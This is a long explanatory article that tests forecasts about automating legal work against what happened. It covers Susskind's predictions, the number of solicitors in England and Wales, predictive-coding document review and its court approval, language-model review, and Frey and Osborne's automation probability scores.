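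**Embedded legal knowledge** is law built into a system so that the user cannot break it. Susskind's example is a computer game of patience, in which a player cannot put a red five on a red six, although a player with real cards could cheat. In late 2023, 15 years after the book, Cross called the idea prescient because of "smart contracts", agreements that software carries out automatically, but described it as only "on the cusp of reality". In a talk reported in *The Legal Profession Isn’t Ready for What's Coming* (2026), by the legal staffing company Axiom, Susskind still described compliance rules built into a company's systems as something to come.

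Private companies had adopted online dispute resolution before the 2013 book. Susskind told Nicholson that eBay handled about 60 million disputes a year and that almost none reached a court. He admitted he had thought in 2008 that such systems would more or less put litigators out of work, and said he now saw new work for those who adapted. The courts moved more slowly. Susskind helped to write a 2015 proposal for online dispute resolution from the Civil Justice Council, an official advisory body, and it had government funding by October 2016. In a speech published by the Judiciary of England and Wales (2026), the Master of the Rolls, who heads civil justice, still described decisions by machine as mostly in the future, with personal injury damages as a likely early case. Susskind was right about the direction of change, but he also helped to bring it about as an adviser to successive chief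 justices for 25 years.

### Pressure on fees and new owners

Susskind named technology as one of three drivers of change, but in 2013 he thought the pressure on fees mattered most, because clients wanted more legal work for less money. Clients had spent about $65 billion on the 100 largest American firms in 2007 and about £10 billion on the 50 largest British ones, and he expected company lawyers to look for savings. He predicted that firms would first change how they charged, then send work to cheaper places, and then automate it.

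The second step did happen. He said in the lecture that SCL reported that, by 2016, clients were regularly splitting large deals so that cheaper regional firms could handle the routine parts. But these firms also employ solicitors. Legal Futures' *ABSs delivering on the promise of innovation, major research concludes* reports that a study by two regulators found that legal businesses used innovation to widen their services, improve quality and win clients, and "not typically" to cut costs. Rose quotes Susskind complaining in 2026 that many elite firms privately see AI as a way to raise profits under their old structure of many junior lawyers per partner. Fees did come under pressure, but this did not force the change in working methods that he expected.

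The remaining driver was liberalisation. The Legal Services Act 2007 allowed non-lawyers to own and manage law firms in England and Wales through alternative business structures (ABSs). Susskind thought that outside investors would never choose hourly billing, expensive offices and many junior lawyers, and would replace lawyers with systems.

Investors entered the market gradually. In June 2014, Legal Futures reported that ABSs took a third of all turnover in personal injury work, which is high in volume and easy to standardise. Across the whole market they were still small in 2016, with 5 percent of firms and 11.7 percent of turnover, according to Legal Futures' *ABSs making their mark in £22bn legal market, report finds*. By October 2024, 1,257 of 9,147 regulated firms, or 14 percent, had an ABS licence, according to Solicitors Journal's *Private equity reshapes UK law firm governance*.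 These numbers are better evidence for the forecast of adoption than for its predicted consequences, because a licence shows who may own or run a firm, not whether the firm works in a new way.

Susskind's gloomy view of the small high-street firm has held up better. Legal Futures' *Consolidation laid bare as number of law firms falls below 9,000* reports that the number of firms fell from 10,885 in July 2010 to 8,987 about 15 years later, and that the number of sole practitioners fell by two-thirds, from 4,030 to 1,367. Some former sole practitioners still work much as before, but under a larger firm that provides the back office and shares the fees.

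The United States hardly followed, and its states generally forbid non-lawyers to own law firms. The two notable exceptions came more than a decade after the English Act. Utah opened a supervised trial of new kinds of provider in 2020, and Arizona dropped its ownership ban from 2021. A reviewer of the second edition of *Tomorrow's Lawyers*, in SCL's *Book Review* (2017), had warned that the book assumed deregulation in many countries and that each country would resist it in its own way.

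### The number of solicitors

Most lawyers in England and Wales are solicitors, who need a certificate to practise. The Law Department Management Blog's *A data point about the number of solicitors practicing in-house in Britain* gives the July 2008 count from the Law Society, the solicitors' professional body. The later figures come from the Solicitors Regulation Authority's *Population of solicitors in England and Wales*.

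| Date | Practising solicitors | Change since July 2008 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| July 2008 | 112,433 | – |
| July 2013 | 127,575 | +13.5 |
| July 2018 | 143,184 | +27.4 |
| July 2023 | 162,128 | +44.2 |
| July 2025 | 173,017 | +53.9 |
| April 2026 | 176,440 | +56.9 |

Comparisons should use the same month each year, because the total usually drops in winter, when the regulator cancels certificates that solicitors have failed to renew. It fell by more than 3,600 between November and December 2025. The Law Gazette reported a total of 109,952 for December 2008, and starting from that figure would exaggerate the growth.

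The profession grew more slowly after 2008. According to Legal Futures' *Growth in number of solicitors starts to slow*, the number of solicitors rose by nearly 50 percent in each of the two decades before 2008 and by 27 percent in the decade after. Extending the old trend in 2008 would have given a forecast of about 168,600 solicitors for 2018, 18 percent too many. A forecast of no change would have been 21 percent too low, and any forecast of a decline would have been further off. Software may have contributed to the slowdown, but the financial crisis is another obvious explanation, and a growing number of solicitors worked inside companies, where some do not need a practising certificate. Since 2018 growth has picked up slightly, from 2.4 to 2.7 percent a year.

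In October 2007, when The Times published extracts from the coming book, Ron Friedmann objected to the forecast on his website, Prism Legal, and proposed a test. The "ultimate indicator", he wrote, would be a fall in the number of lawyers per capita. The population of England and Wales has since grown by roughly an eighth and the number of solicitors by more than half, so there are over a third more solicitors per person. England liberalised its legal market and the United States mostly did not, yet the English profession grew much faster. The two countries differ in many other ways, but the comparison does not support the idea that liberalisation would reduce the number of lawyers.

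### Why critics doubted him, and what his defenders say

Friedmann had left a large law firm in 1998 to join a company that built expert systems, and by 2007 he worked for an outsourcing business. His objection came from trying to sell the kinds of services Susskind predicted. He wrote that nobody had found a way to make interactive advice systems profitable beyond niche uses, at least in work for businesses. Outsourcing was growing, but it did not replace the most difficult legal work or the reassurance that many clients wanted. He also asked whether new kinds of legal problems would replace the work that machines took over.

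That last question explains much of what followed. A Jotwell review of *The Future of the Professions* argues more generally that the path from custom work to commodity may describe particular legal issues, as lawyers gain experience with them, rather than the profession as a whole. The tenth data-protection policy is much cheaper to write than the first, but by then clients are asking about something else. Abrahams gives privacy and cybersecurity as examples of fields that recently became major sources of work. He adds that email created more work for lawyers rather than saving them time, because it left them with thousands or even millions of messages to search in a single case.

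Unmet demand also helps explain how the technologies Susskind described could spread while the profession kept growing. He had written since 1996 about a "latent legal market" of people who need legal help but cannot afford it or do not dare to ask. An online service that mainly reaches those people can serve half a million customers without taking many from lawyers.

Boon complained in 2010 that Susskind was arguing with lawyers who thought computers could never do legal work, when most businesses adopt technology before they need it. Yet he doubted that lawyers would fully computerise any part of their work unless they were forced to, and gave the electronic filing of court claims as an example.

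Susskind's defenders reply that people have always laughed at his predictions, which then came true. Their favourite example is his 1996 prediction that email would become the main way for lawyers and clients to communicate, for which some called him dangerous or possibly insane. Flaherty tells this story and asks, "Isn’t that what being right looks like?" In *Back to the Future*, Nelson and Simek (2013) reviewed his 1990s predictions and found that he had also foreseen video hearings, online learning and electronic case management. They found few mistakes, chiefly his expectation that televisions and computers would merge within three to five years.

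Their verdict on those predictions is fair, but almost everything on the list concerns how lawyers communicate and handle information. Lawyers adopted email and video calls and went on selling the same advice. Susskind's success with those forecasts is little evidence that he was right about software replacing the advice itself. The case for calling him early but right is much weaker there, because the number of solicitors has risen steadily, although he indicated it would fall.

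### Could the thesis have failed?

Parts of Susskind's forecast could not be tested. He predicted "the end of outdated lawyers", but a lawyer who is still in business can always be described as not outdated. "Traditional" has a similar weakness, because a solicitor who now drafts contracts with AI could be called either a traditional lawyer who survived or one of the new kinds of lawyer he foresaw. At a talk in 2014, reported by the California Bar Journal, he said that very powerful computing "could" be used in law in 10 to 20 years, which no outcome would contradict. He also told Nicholson that he had no single vision of the future and was laying out a "buffet" of possibilities, which may help a managing partner plan ahead but can't be judged right or wrong.

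Other parts of Susskind's forecast could be proved wrong. f/k/a's *The End of Lawyers? or The Cartel's Last Stand?* (2007) quotes his claim, from the Times extracts, that conventional legal advisers would become "much less prominent in society than today". He gave no deadline, but the profession is larger 19 years later, which is evidence against the claim. His forecast that document assembly would match the spreadsheet before 2020 had a date and a rough standard, and it failed. So did his forecast of fundamental change by 2016, and then by 2020. He told Nicholson that the number of deeply expert advisers in law would fall "in relative terms" over the decades. Testing that would require a separate count of such advisers, but the regulator counts certificates. The 2015 forecast of unemployment among professionals cannot be judged yet, because "decades" means about 2035 at the earliest.

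In the extract from the 2008 book, Susskind also thought it naive to extrapolate from recent behaviour to 2016, because technology would bring discontinuities. For the size of the profession, crude extrapolation proved more accurate than any prediction of a break in the trend.

### His forecasts since 2023

Susskind stands by his prediction. UK Human Rights Blog's *Law Pod UK latest episode* (2023) notes that the new edition of *Tomorrow's Lawyers* predicts more change in law over the next two decades than over the past two centuries. In March 2025 he wrote in The Times that there would be little work left for traditional lawyers by 2035 if the leaders of most AI companies were right about the pace of progress. LexisNexis' *Legal AI won’t replace you. Poor judgement will* (2025), a blog post from a company that sells software to lawyers, called the article "mostly nonsense". But his forecast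 is hard to refute because it depends on the AI leaders' predictions, which would be wrong if lawyers were still busy in 2035.

He has also become more careful about the near term. At the Axiom event in June 2026, he said that AI would mainly be a productivity tool for legal teams for the next two or three years. But he also said that it would reduce the need for some junior work and that firms were already hiring fewer graduates. He now makes more allowance for slow adoption, too. In the Susskinds' research on nine professions, only the clergy took up new technology more slowly than lawyers.

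Susskind's newest forecast is easier to test than most of the old ones because it gives a date for a specific capability. In the 30th anniversary edition of *The Future of Law*, published in September 2026, he expects generative AI to be reliable for most practical legal purposes by the early 2030s. He expects that most systems will then need no human supervision, and that keeping a person involved will more likely make the results worse. Researchers could test this by giving the same legal problems to an AI system alone and to one supervised by a lawyer, then asking independent experts to mark the answers without knowing which was which. The forecast is also based on a different kind of machine from his earlier work. In his 1986 doctoral thesis, he could not see how computers might ever show a lawyer's creativity or common sense, and AI had only a small part in the 2008 book.

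Senior judges disagree about what this would do to the profession. The Master of the Rolls said in April 2026 that machine decisions did not mean the end of lawyers or judges. Hilborne (2026), in *Sales*, reports that Lord Sales, the deputy president of the Supreme Court, predicted that AI may lead to a smaller and better-trained "expert cadre" of lawyers and judges who supervise it. For that to happen, the number of lawyers would have to fall, but as of April 2026 the regulator's count was 3 percent higher than a year before.

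## Software that reviews documents for lawsuits

On 5 March 2011 the New York Times ran a front-page article by its technology reporter John Markoff, "Armies of Expensive Lawyers, Replaced by Cheaper Software". Susskind wrote about the whole of a lawyer's work, but Markoff's article was about discovery, the stage of a lawsuit in which each side must hand over documents relevant to the dispute. Remus and Levy later wrote that Markoff's warning had become common wisdom.

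Language Log's *Legal automation* (2011), a commentary by the linguist Mark Liberman, reproduces the article's cost comparison. In 1978, five television studios drawn into an antitrust case against CBS spent over $2.2 million on searching six million documents, and much of the money went to lawyers and paralegals. In January 2011, a Californian company, Blackstone Discovery, helped analyse 1.5 million documents for less than $100,000. The cost per document fell from about 37 cents to less than 7 cents. Consumer prices more than tripled over the same period, so the cost fell more than sixteenfold after adjusting for inflation. The article also included an executive's much bolder estimate, which the blog mile181 (2011) relayed as one lawyer replacing 500 in some cases.

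A sixteenfold saving is far smaller than 500 to one. Software fees may explain part of the gap, but the 500-to-one figure probably described an exceptional case. It is also unclear whether Blackstone's price included the cost of having lawyers read the documents the software selected.

According to mile181, experts expected the technology to leave fewer legal jobs in future, but they gave no date. Markoff also quoted Tom Mitchell, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, who said that within ten years computers would understand "quite a bit about language". His forecast was loosely worded but about right, since ChatGPT came out less than twelve years later and other language models were available before it. Liberman thought the software had little to do with young lawyers' troubles in 2011, which he blamed on the recession and on law schools that recruited too many students.

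### How the software picks documents

As a new lawyer in the late 1990s, Shannon Capone Kirk spent weeks in warehouses and conference rooms, reading boxes of paper documents and marking the relevant pages with sticky notes (WGBH interview, *From Post-it Notes to Algorithms*, 2017). Technology-assisted review, also called predictive coding, replaces most of that reading with a classifier.

The process is easiest to follow in the first American case in which a judge approved it. Five women had sued the advertising group Publicis and its public relations subsidiary MSL for sex discrimination, and MSL had about three million electronic documents to search. Peck (2012), in *Da Silva Moore v. Publicis Groupe*, described the plan:

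1. Lawyers label a sample. MSL's senior lawyers marked 2,399 random documents as relevant or not, then added several thousand more that they had found mainly through keyword searches.
2. The classifier ranks the rest. It uses the labelled documents to give every other document a score between 0 and 100. Over seven rounds, the lawyers would check at least 500 more documents each time, until the scores settled down.
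3. The lawyers choose a cut-off. They review the documents above it, and nobody reads most of those below.
4. A random check estimates what they have missed. MSL would read another 2,399 documents from the discarded pile.

The sample size comes from a standard formula. For 95 percent confidence and a margin of error of two percentage points,

n = 1.96² × 0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 0.02² ≈ 2,401

and a small correction for a collection of three million brings that down to 2,399. A collection ten times as large would need only about two more documents in the sample, so the method saves most in the largest cases.

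Researchers judge a review by two percentages. Recall is the share of relevant documents that the review finds. Precision is the share of the documents it picks that are relevant.

Suppose a company has a million documents, of which 20,000 are relevant, and a reviewer gets through 50 an hour. Reading everything would take 20,000 hours. With the software, the work might look like this:

| Stage | Documents read | Hours |
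|---|---|---|
| Labelling the sample | 5,000 | 100 |
| Reading everything above the cut-off | 60,000 | 1,200 |
| Random check of the discards | 2,400 | 48 |
| Total | 67,400 | 1,348 |

The company saves 18,652 hours, or 93 percent. If the lawyers find 16,000 of the 20,000 relevant documents, the other 4,000 remain among the 935,000 discards. The lawyers don't know that number, but their random check of 2,400 discards will find about ten relevant documents. Scaling up gives an estimate of 3,900 missed documents and a recall of about 80 percent. Because the estimate is based on only ten documents, the 95 percent confidence interval for recall is wide, from about 69 to 90 percent.

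In this example, one reviewer replaces about 15. To replace 500, a reviewer would have to look at no more than 2,000 documents in the whole case, including the sample and the final check.

### Is it as accurate as reading everything?

People who read every page miss relevant documents too. The most influential evidence is *Technology-Assisted Review in E-Discovery Can Be More Effective and More Efficient* (Grossman and Cormack, 2011). It used the results of a 2009 exercise run by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, in which teams searched 836,165 emails and attachments from the collapsed energy company Enron in response to mock legal requests. The paper compared two of the teams, from the commercial search firm H5 and the University of Waterloo, with law students and professional reviewers who had read samples of the same documents. Senior lawyers settled the decisions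 that the teams appealed.

| Request about | Recall, software-assisted (%) | Recall, manual (%) | Precision, software-assisted (%) | Precision, manual (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prepaid commodity deals | 77.8 | 75.6 | 91.2 | 5.0 |
| Deals under one accounting rule | 67.3 | 79.9 | 88.4 | 26.7 |
| Financial forecasts | 86.5 | 25.2 | 69.2 | 12.5 |
| Destroying or keeping documents | 76.2 | 36.9 | 84.4 | 25.5 |
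| Football and gambling | 76.1 | 79.0 | 90.7 | 89.0 |
| Average | 76.7 | 59.3 | 84.7 | 31.7 |

The software-assisted teams read an average of 1.9 percent of the documents. Their precision was much higher than that of full manual review, and the difference was statistically significant. Their average recall was also higher, but that difference came from two of the five requests and was not significant. The safer conclusion is that they found about as many relevant documents as full manual review, with far fewer false alarms and far less reading.

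Grossman and Cormack also looked at 211 relevant documents that professional reviewers had missed on two of the requests. They judged 65 percent of the misses to be plain mistakes. One reviewer, asked to find documents about shredding, had rejected an email whose author planned to be shredding until 11am.

The comparison favoured the software in some ways. Cormack worked on the Waterloo entry, and he and Grossman chose the two of the eleven teams that seemed most likely to beat manual review. The teams could also appeal against the manual reviewers' decisions, which gave them a chance to correct the answer key where it counted against them. People still did much of the work. The Waterloo team spent about 118 hours on four requests and looked at every document it submitted, while H5 relied on many very precise search queries. The study shows that skilled teams with good software can beat manual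 review, but a law firm can't use it to predict how well an ordinary product will do.

Keyword search was another alternative to the software, besides full reading. Grossman and Cormack describe a 1985 experiment in which paralegals searched by keyword until they believed they had found 75 percent of the relevant documents, when they had found 20 percent.

Any accuracy figure depends on whose judgement counts as correct. In another study that Grossman and Cormack describe, two professional teams reviewed the same 5,000 documents from a telecoms merger. The teams agreed on only 28 percent of the documents that at least one of them considered relevant.

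### What the courts made of it

Andrew Peck, the magistrate judge in *Da Silva Moore*, had written in October 2011 that many lawyers seemed to be waiting for a court to approve predictive coding before they used it. His February 2012 opinion approved it for "appropriate cases". He pointed out that the parties had agreed to use the software, contrary to many blogs' claims that he had ordered it. They were arguing about the details, chiefly the cut-off. MSL wanted to review and hand over only the 40,000 highest-ranked documents, at an estimated $5 each, or $200,000 in all. Peck refused to set a cut-off before anyone knew how many relevant documents it would exclude. He expected the software to be clearly better than the alternatives and much cheaper, but not perfect. A district judge upheld his ruling that April, according to Norton Rose Fulbright's *US Judge Allows Use Of Computer Software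 For Assessing Relevancy* (2012).

Three years later a federal appeals court considered a case about the kind of work the software was taking over. David Lola, a contract lawyer who reviewed documents for the law firm Skadden in 2012 and 2013, had sued for overtime pay, which the law does not guarantee to people who are practising law. He claimed that he worked under close supervision, mostly checking which search terms appeared and sorting documents into categories, according to Law and the Workplace's *Second Circuit Revives Contract Attorney's Misclassification Suit* (2015). The court let the case proceed. It said that, on a fair reading of his complaint, Lola "provided services that a machine could have provided", as quoted in Fox Rothschild's *Second Circuit Reverses on Lawyer Professional Exemption Case* (2015). Both sides had agreed at the hearing that someone who does only such tasks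 is not practising law.

The ruling did not cover all review work. In *Henig v. Quinn Emanuel*, a lower court found that another contract reviewer had practised law, because he had picked out key documents and commented on whether some were privileged (Law and the Workplace, *Federal Court Says Document Review by Contract Attorney Is Exempt Work*, 2016). *Lola v. Skadden and the Automation of the Legal Profession* (Simon, Lindsay and colleagues, 2018) considers how the reasoning in Lola's case, which concerned overtime, could affect lawyers' monopoly, since licensing rules protect only work that counts as practising law. That reasoning also makes forecasts harder to check, because if a task stops being legal practice once a machine can do it, the claim that machines will never practise law is true by definition.

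### Adoption, prices and the reviewers

Lawyers now commonly use the software to find relevant documents, according to Arnold & Porter's *Generative AI for Privilege Review* (2026). Many still have people read documents one by one for privilege, the right to withhold confidential communications with a lawyer, because the software has been worse at recognising privileged documents than relevant ones. The economist Frank Levy told WGBH that by 2017 document review took up only about 4 percent of lawyers' time at top firms.

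Lawsuits involved far more documents by then. In the first phase of *Da Silva Moore*, an employment dispute at one company, MSL agreed to search the records of thirty people. These came to three million documents, or roughly 100,000 per person, half as many as in a 1978 antitrust case that involved five television studios. Two cases cannot give a growth rate, but they show why counting the hours saved exaggerates the jobs lost. At MSL's own estimate of $5 a document, reading everything would have cost $15 million, which it is hard to imagine MSL paying. Without the software, it would probably have relied on keyword searches, argued for a narrower search or settled, and most of the lawyers counted as replaced would never have had the work.

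People still review documents for a living. ComplexDiscovery's *The Pricing Pulse* (2026), based on a survey of 53 people in the industry, gives the prices clients pay for human reviewers. For remote review, 42 percent of respondents put the rate at $25 to $40 an hour and 36 percent put it higher. Of the 30 who could give a price per document for on-site review, 28 said 50 cents or more. MSL's figure of $5 per document was one party's estimate for a law firm's review in one case, so comparing it with the survey prices does not show how much prices have fallen.

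Changes in the reviewers' own pay and numbers are much less clear. The official statistics have no separate category for them, and the prices above include the agency's share. A reader commented under Liberman's post that temporary reviewers in Washington were paid $50 an hour in 2011. If that was typical, pay has fallen, because many clients now pay agencies less than $50 for an hour of review. But one comment is very weak evidence, and cheaper remote labour could explain a fall as well as software could.

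Markoff was therefore right about the task of document review. The expectation of fewer legal jobs has so far proved wrong for lawyers and paralegals, whose numbers have both grown since 2011. There is no good way to tell whether it was right for contract reviewers.

### Did the software create legal jobs?

James Bessen, an economist at Boston University, used document review as an example of automation that does not destroy jobs. *How Computer Automation Affects Occupations* (Bessen 2016) noted that the software had become a billion-dollar business since the late 1990s, doing work that paralegals used to do, while the number of paralegals grew strongly. In The Atlantic, Bessen wrote that the number of paralegals and support workers had grown by more than 50,000 since 2000, and the number of lawyers by a quarter of a million.

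Bessen explained this by distinguishing partial from complete automation. When a machine does only part of a job, it can lower prices and raise demand enough to keep everyone employed, as in the earlier wills example. In law, cheaper discovery could make more lawsuits worth bringing, as Liberman had feared in 2011. Bessen found that only one of the 271 occupations in the 1950 US census, elevator operator, had disappeared mainly because of automation.

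Legal jobs did grow, but the timing makes it hard to credit the software. Much of the period Bessen studied came before *Da Silva Moore*, when electronic discovery often meant storing files and searching them by keyword. Paralegal employment also grew much more slowly between 2008 and 2018, as predictive coding spread, than in the decade before. The slowdown doesn't prove that the software destroyed jobs, though, because the financial crisis and outsourcing came at the same time.

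Bessen's wider statistical evidence has a similar limit. Across detailed US occupations from 1980 to 2013, average computer use was associated with 1.7 percent faster job growth a year in the occupation itself. But occupations grew more slowly when other workers in their industry used computers, and the combined figure was only 0.45 percent a year. Bessen called this association "not necessarily causal", as quoted in antidismal's *How computer automation affects* (2016). Employers may buy more computers for occupations that are already growing.

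The losses in neighbouring occupations matter for law. In Bessen's example from publishing, graphic designers with computers replaced typesetters. Kirk, who had started among the boxes of paper, ran the electronic discovery practice at the law firm Ropes & Gray by 2017. Her career fits Bessen's account of work moving to people with new skills. But a contract reviewer who lost work to the same software might have left law altogether, and growth in the profession's total employment would hide that loss.

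A better test would compare employment in litigation with employment in fields that have little discovery, such as drafting wills, before and after firms adopted predictive coding. If cheap document review had created jobs, employment in litigation should have grown faster. Bessen's figures do not separate these fields. They are strong evidence that there was no large net loss of legal jobs up to 2016, but only weak evidence of any gain.

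### What language models changed

A language model reviews each document by following written instructions that explain what counts as relevant, so lawyers no longer need to label thousands of documents to train a classifier.

In June 2026 the law firm Redgrave published a comparison of review methods on 45,004 documents from American opioid litigation. Cameron's *Gen AI TAR* reports that a language-model tool from the software company Relativity found 88 percent of the relevant documents, while a team of 24 people using Relativity's older classifier found 64 percent. Relativity's *Putting Gen AI to the Test* advertises a 98 percent cut in review hours.

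Cormack and Grossman (2026), in *Comparing GenAI to Machine Learning and Manual Review for eDiscovery*, reanalysed the data and objected that the two figures measure different things. The 64 percent counts only documents that both the classifier and the human team picked, while the language model's figure had no such human filter. The team had rejected 34 percent of the documents that the expert judge considered relevant, so no method that required the team's approval could have found more than 66 percent. The language model found 59.5 percent with the same human filter, and the older classifier found 97.2 percent without it.

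That last figure overstates how well the classifier did, because it selected 34,409 documents, about three-quarters of the collection and more than anyone would want to hand over. Another classifier provides a stronger case against the language model. It was trained on only 2,000 of the team's decisions, did about as well, and ran in seconds on ordinary computers once the documents were prepared. Cormack and Grossman developed that method, so they have an interest in the result, and all the results come from one case with only 73 relevant documents in the expert's sample. Still, the study gives little support to the idea that language models have made review much more accurate.

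More capable models may not score much better, because people disagree about what is relevant. Cormack and Grossman cite an archivist who reviewed the same documents twice. Of the documents he selected at least once, he selected between 60 and 81 percent both times, depending on the category. Even software that understood English perfectly would look inaccurate when measured against judgements like these.

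Language models have made a clearer difference to price. In the last part of ComplexDiscovery's survey, 34 respondents named a price per document for review by language model, and 30 of them named 50 cents or less. Human review usually starts at 50 cents. The price may have fallen further. A comment published by the law firm Finnegan describes a price war that began in October 2025, when Relativity included unlimited AI review in its standard subscription. But Cormack and Grossman found documentation that describes a limited allowance with extra charges beyond it, and Relativity would not tell them how large either was.

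Winston & Strawn's *Guardrails Before Greenlights* (January 2026) reported that no court had yet declared it reasonable to let a language model decide which documents to hand over. It also expressed doubt that such models would largely replace traditional review that year. No court had approved predictive coding in 2011 either, but approval came within months of Peck's complaint that lawyers were waiting for it.

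## Frey and Osborne's automation probabilities

In September 2013 the economist Carl Benedikt Frey and the machine-learning researcher Michael Osborne, both at Oxford, published the most famous forecast of the period, *The Future of Employment*. They cited Markoff's article on document review as evidence that algorithms were taking over tasks from paralegals and from contract and patent lawyers. Their example was Symantec's Clearwell system, which had sorted more than 570,000 documents in two days. But Frey and Osborne wanted to estimate which whole occupations computers could take over, not just single tasks such as sorting documents.

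### From 70 labels to 702 scores

The estimate started from expert opinion. Drawing on a workshop in Oxford's engineering department, Frey, Osborne and a group of machine-learning researchers labelled the 70 occupations they felt most confident about. They worked from the job descriptions and task lists in the government's O*NET database and asked whether state-of-the-art equipment could perform the tasks, assuming that enough data was available. They marked an occupation as automatable (1) only if they thought a computer could do all of its tasks, and as not automatable (0) otherwise. They marked 37 of the 70 as automatable.

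To extend the labels to other occupations, Frey and Osborne needed a theory of what computers could not yet do. They named three "engineering bottlenecks" and argued that automating almost any other task was already largely possible, given enough data. They used nine job characteristics from O*NET to represent the bottlenecks.

| Obstacle | O*NET characteristics | The difficulty in 2013 |
|---|---|---|
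| Perception and manipulation | Finger dexterity, manual dexterity, work in cramped spaces | Robots could not reliably recognise and handle irregular objects in cluttered places |
| Creative intelligence | Originality, knowledge of fine arts | Nobody could state what makes a new idea valuable clearly enough to program it |
| Social intelligence | Social perceptiveness, negotiation, persuasion, assisting and caring for others | Programs lacked common-sense knowledge and struggled to recognise emotions |

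O*NET rates most of these characteristics by level. Screwing in a light bulb requires a low level of manual dexterity, packing oranges quickly requires a medium level, and open-heart surgery requires a high level.

A statistical method called a Gaussian process classifier then turned the nine ratings for each occupation into a probability. It works roughly by similarity. An occupation gets a high score if the labelled occupations with similar ratings were mostly automatable, and a score near 0.5 if it resembles none of them. More exactly, the method estimates a hidden quantity f, which can take any value, and converts it into a probability P between 0 and 1:

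P = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−f))

An f of 0 gives a probability of 0.5, an f of 2.75 gives 0.94, and an f of −3.3 gives about 0.035. In Frey and Osborne's model, the effect of one characteristic can depend on the level of the others, whereas in Remus and Levy's example of the judge, each fact about a case moved the prediction in one direction by a fixed amount.

To test the classifier, Frey and Osborne hid half of the 70 labels at random, had it estimate them from the other half, and repeated this 100 times. Given one automatable and one non-automatable occupation from the hidden half, the classifier ranked the automatable one higher about 89 percent of the time. A simpler linear model did so 83 percent of the time. The classifier's good result shows only that it could reproduce the experts' opinions, which might be wrong.

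Frey and Osborne sorted all 702 occupations, which covered about 97 percent of US employment in 2010, into three groups by score. Occupations that scored 0.7 or more were classed as high risk and accounted for 47 percent of jobs. The medium-risk group accounted for 19 percent, and the low-risk group, with scores below 0.3, for 33 percent. The famous 47 percent is therefore the share of jobs in occupations that reached a chosen cutoff. It counts all cashiers in full, since they scored 0.97, and leaves out delivery drivers, who scored 0.69.

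### The scores for lawyers, accountants and other advisers

The paper's appendix lists every score. Rank 1 is the least automatable occupation and rank 702 the most.

| Occupation | Hand label | Score | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physicians and surgeons | 0 | 0.0042 | 15 |
| Lawyers | 0 | 0.035 | 115 |
| Personal financial advisers | None | 0.58 | 324 |
| Accountants and auditors | 1 | 0.94 | 589 |
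| Paralegals and legal assistants | 1 | 0.94 | 609 |
| Loan officers | 1 | 0.98 | 686 |
| Tax preparers | None | 0.99 | 695 |
| Insurance underwriters | 1 | 0.99 | 698 |

Frey and Osborne put paralegals near the top of their automation scale and lawyers near the bottom. They argued that computers were already substituting for paralegals, but that fully automating a lawyer's work would also require creative and social intelligence. They expected automated legal research to help lawyers in the medium term, because lawyers use the research that paralegals produce.

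The paper's model of production explains how the same software could harm one group and help the other. Output Q depends on work that computers can do, whether people (L_S) or computers (C) do it, and on work that only people can do (L_NS):

Q = (L_S + C)^(1−β) × L_NS^β

If β is 0.5 and a law firm uses 100 hours of research and 100 hours of negotiation and argument, its output is 100 units. If software brings the research up to the equivalent of 400 hours, output doubles to 200. An extra hour of negotiation then adds twice as much output as before, and an extra hour of research adds half as much. The lawyer who negotiates therefore gains, while the paralegal who does the research loses unless they move to other tasks.

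Frey and Osborne wrote that their model's contrasting predictions for lawyers and paralegals were "strikingly in line" with technological trends. But they had labelled lawyers 0 (not automatable) and paralegals 1 (automatable) by hand before they ran the classifier, so the result mostly reflects their opinion. By 2025, the numbers of lawyers and paralegals in the United States had both grown.

The classifier's probabilities did not always match the experts' labels, though. The experts had labelled judges as not automatable and their law clerks as automatable, but the classifier gave judges a probability of 0.40 and clerks 0.41. Nine of the 70 occupations were on the opposite side of the 0.7 line from their label.

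Tax preparers and financial advisers are the only occupations in the table whose scores were assigned without a hand label. The score of 0.58 for financial advisers is hard to interpret. It could mean that the job mixes automatable work with persuasion, or that the classifier had few similar occupations to compare it with. The paper mentions Future Advisor, a service that used AI to offer personalised financial advice at lower cost, but does not discuss the score.

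### What the paper claimed and how people read it

The paper forecast what machines would be able to do within "some unspecified number of years, perhaps a decade or two", so the longer deadline is 2033. Frey and Osborne left out future wages, the price of equipment, regulation and public resistance, all of which affect whether an employer buys a machine. They considered only jobs that existed in 2010, not new ones that technology might create.

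Other passages read more like a forecast of job losses. Frey and Osborne suggested reading the probabilities as a rough timeline, with computers likely to replace workers in the high-probability occupations "relatively soon". They described a first wave that would replace most workers in transport, logistics and office support. After a slowdown, a second wave would follow once engineers had overcome the obstacles to automating creative and social tasks. Readers who expected mass unemployment overlooked the paper's caveats, but these passages gave them some reason to expect it.

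Journalists and other writers often dropped the caveats. As late as 2023, Benanav misread the paper even while attacking its forecast, writing in *The revolution will not be brought to you by ChatGPT* that it had claimed 47 percent of jobs "would disappear to automation within one to two decades". The LSE blog post *Are the robots about to take all the jobs* complained that the media had a "near insatiable appetite" for such stories and had paid little attention to a much lower estimate.

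According to Williams (2020), in *Carl Benedikt Frey*, Barack Obama's Council of Economic Advisers and the Bank of England both adopted the method, and the bank estimated that 35 percent of British jobs were at risk of automation. An architect of Finland's 2017–2018 basic income experiment also cited the study. Other researchers applied the American scores to Germany, Japan, Singapore, South Africa and 40 developing countries, often without asking whether the jobs there involved the same work.

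Frey and Osborne did not forecast employment, so Brier scores based on job numbers don't measure their accuracy. If 0.94 is misread as the chance that the number of accountants would shrink, it scores (0.94 − 0)² = 0.88, because the number grew. That is much worse than the 0.25 a coin toss would have scored. The same misreading gives the 0.035 for lawyers a score of about 0.001, which is almost perfect.

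### Doubts about the labels and the model

The most thorough critique was *Behind the headline number* (2019), by the University of Melbourne economists Coelli and Borland, who objected to the label for accountants in particular. O*NET's task list for accountants and auditors includes interviewing staff, advising managers and designing accounting systems. It is hard to see how anyone in 2013 could have thought computers could do all of that. The label looks less strange now that language models can interpret a set of accounts and draft a report on it, but that software did not exist when the experts chose it.

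The experts also assumed that enough data would be available, which overlooked the work of collecting it. Coelli and Borland looked at 13 of the analytical and professional occupations that the experts had labelled automatable. In 12 of them, gathering information was at least as important as in the average occupation. A loan officer, for example, may have to find out whether a small business is telling the truth about its debts.

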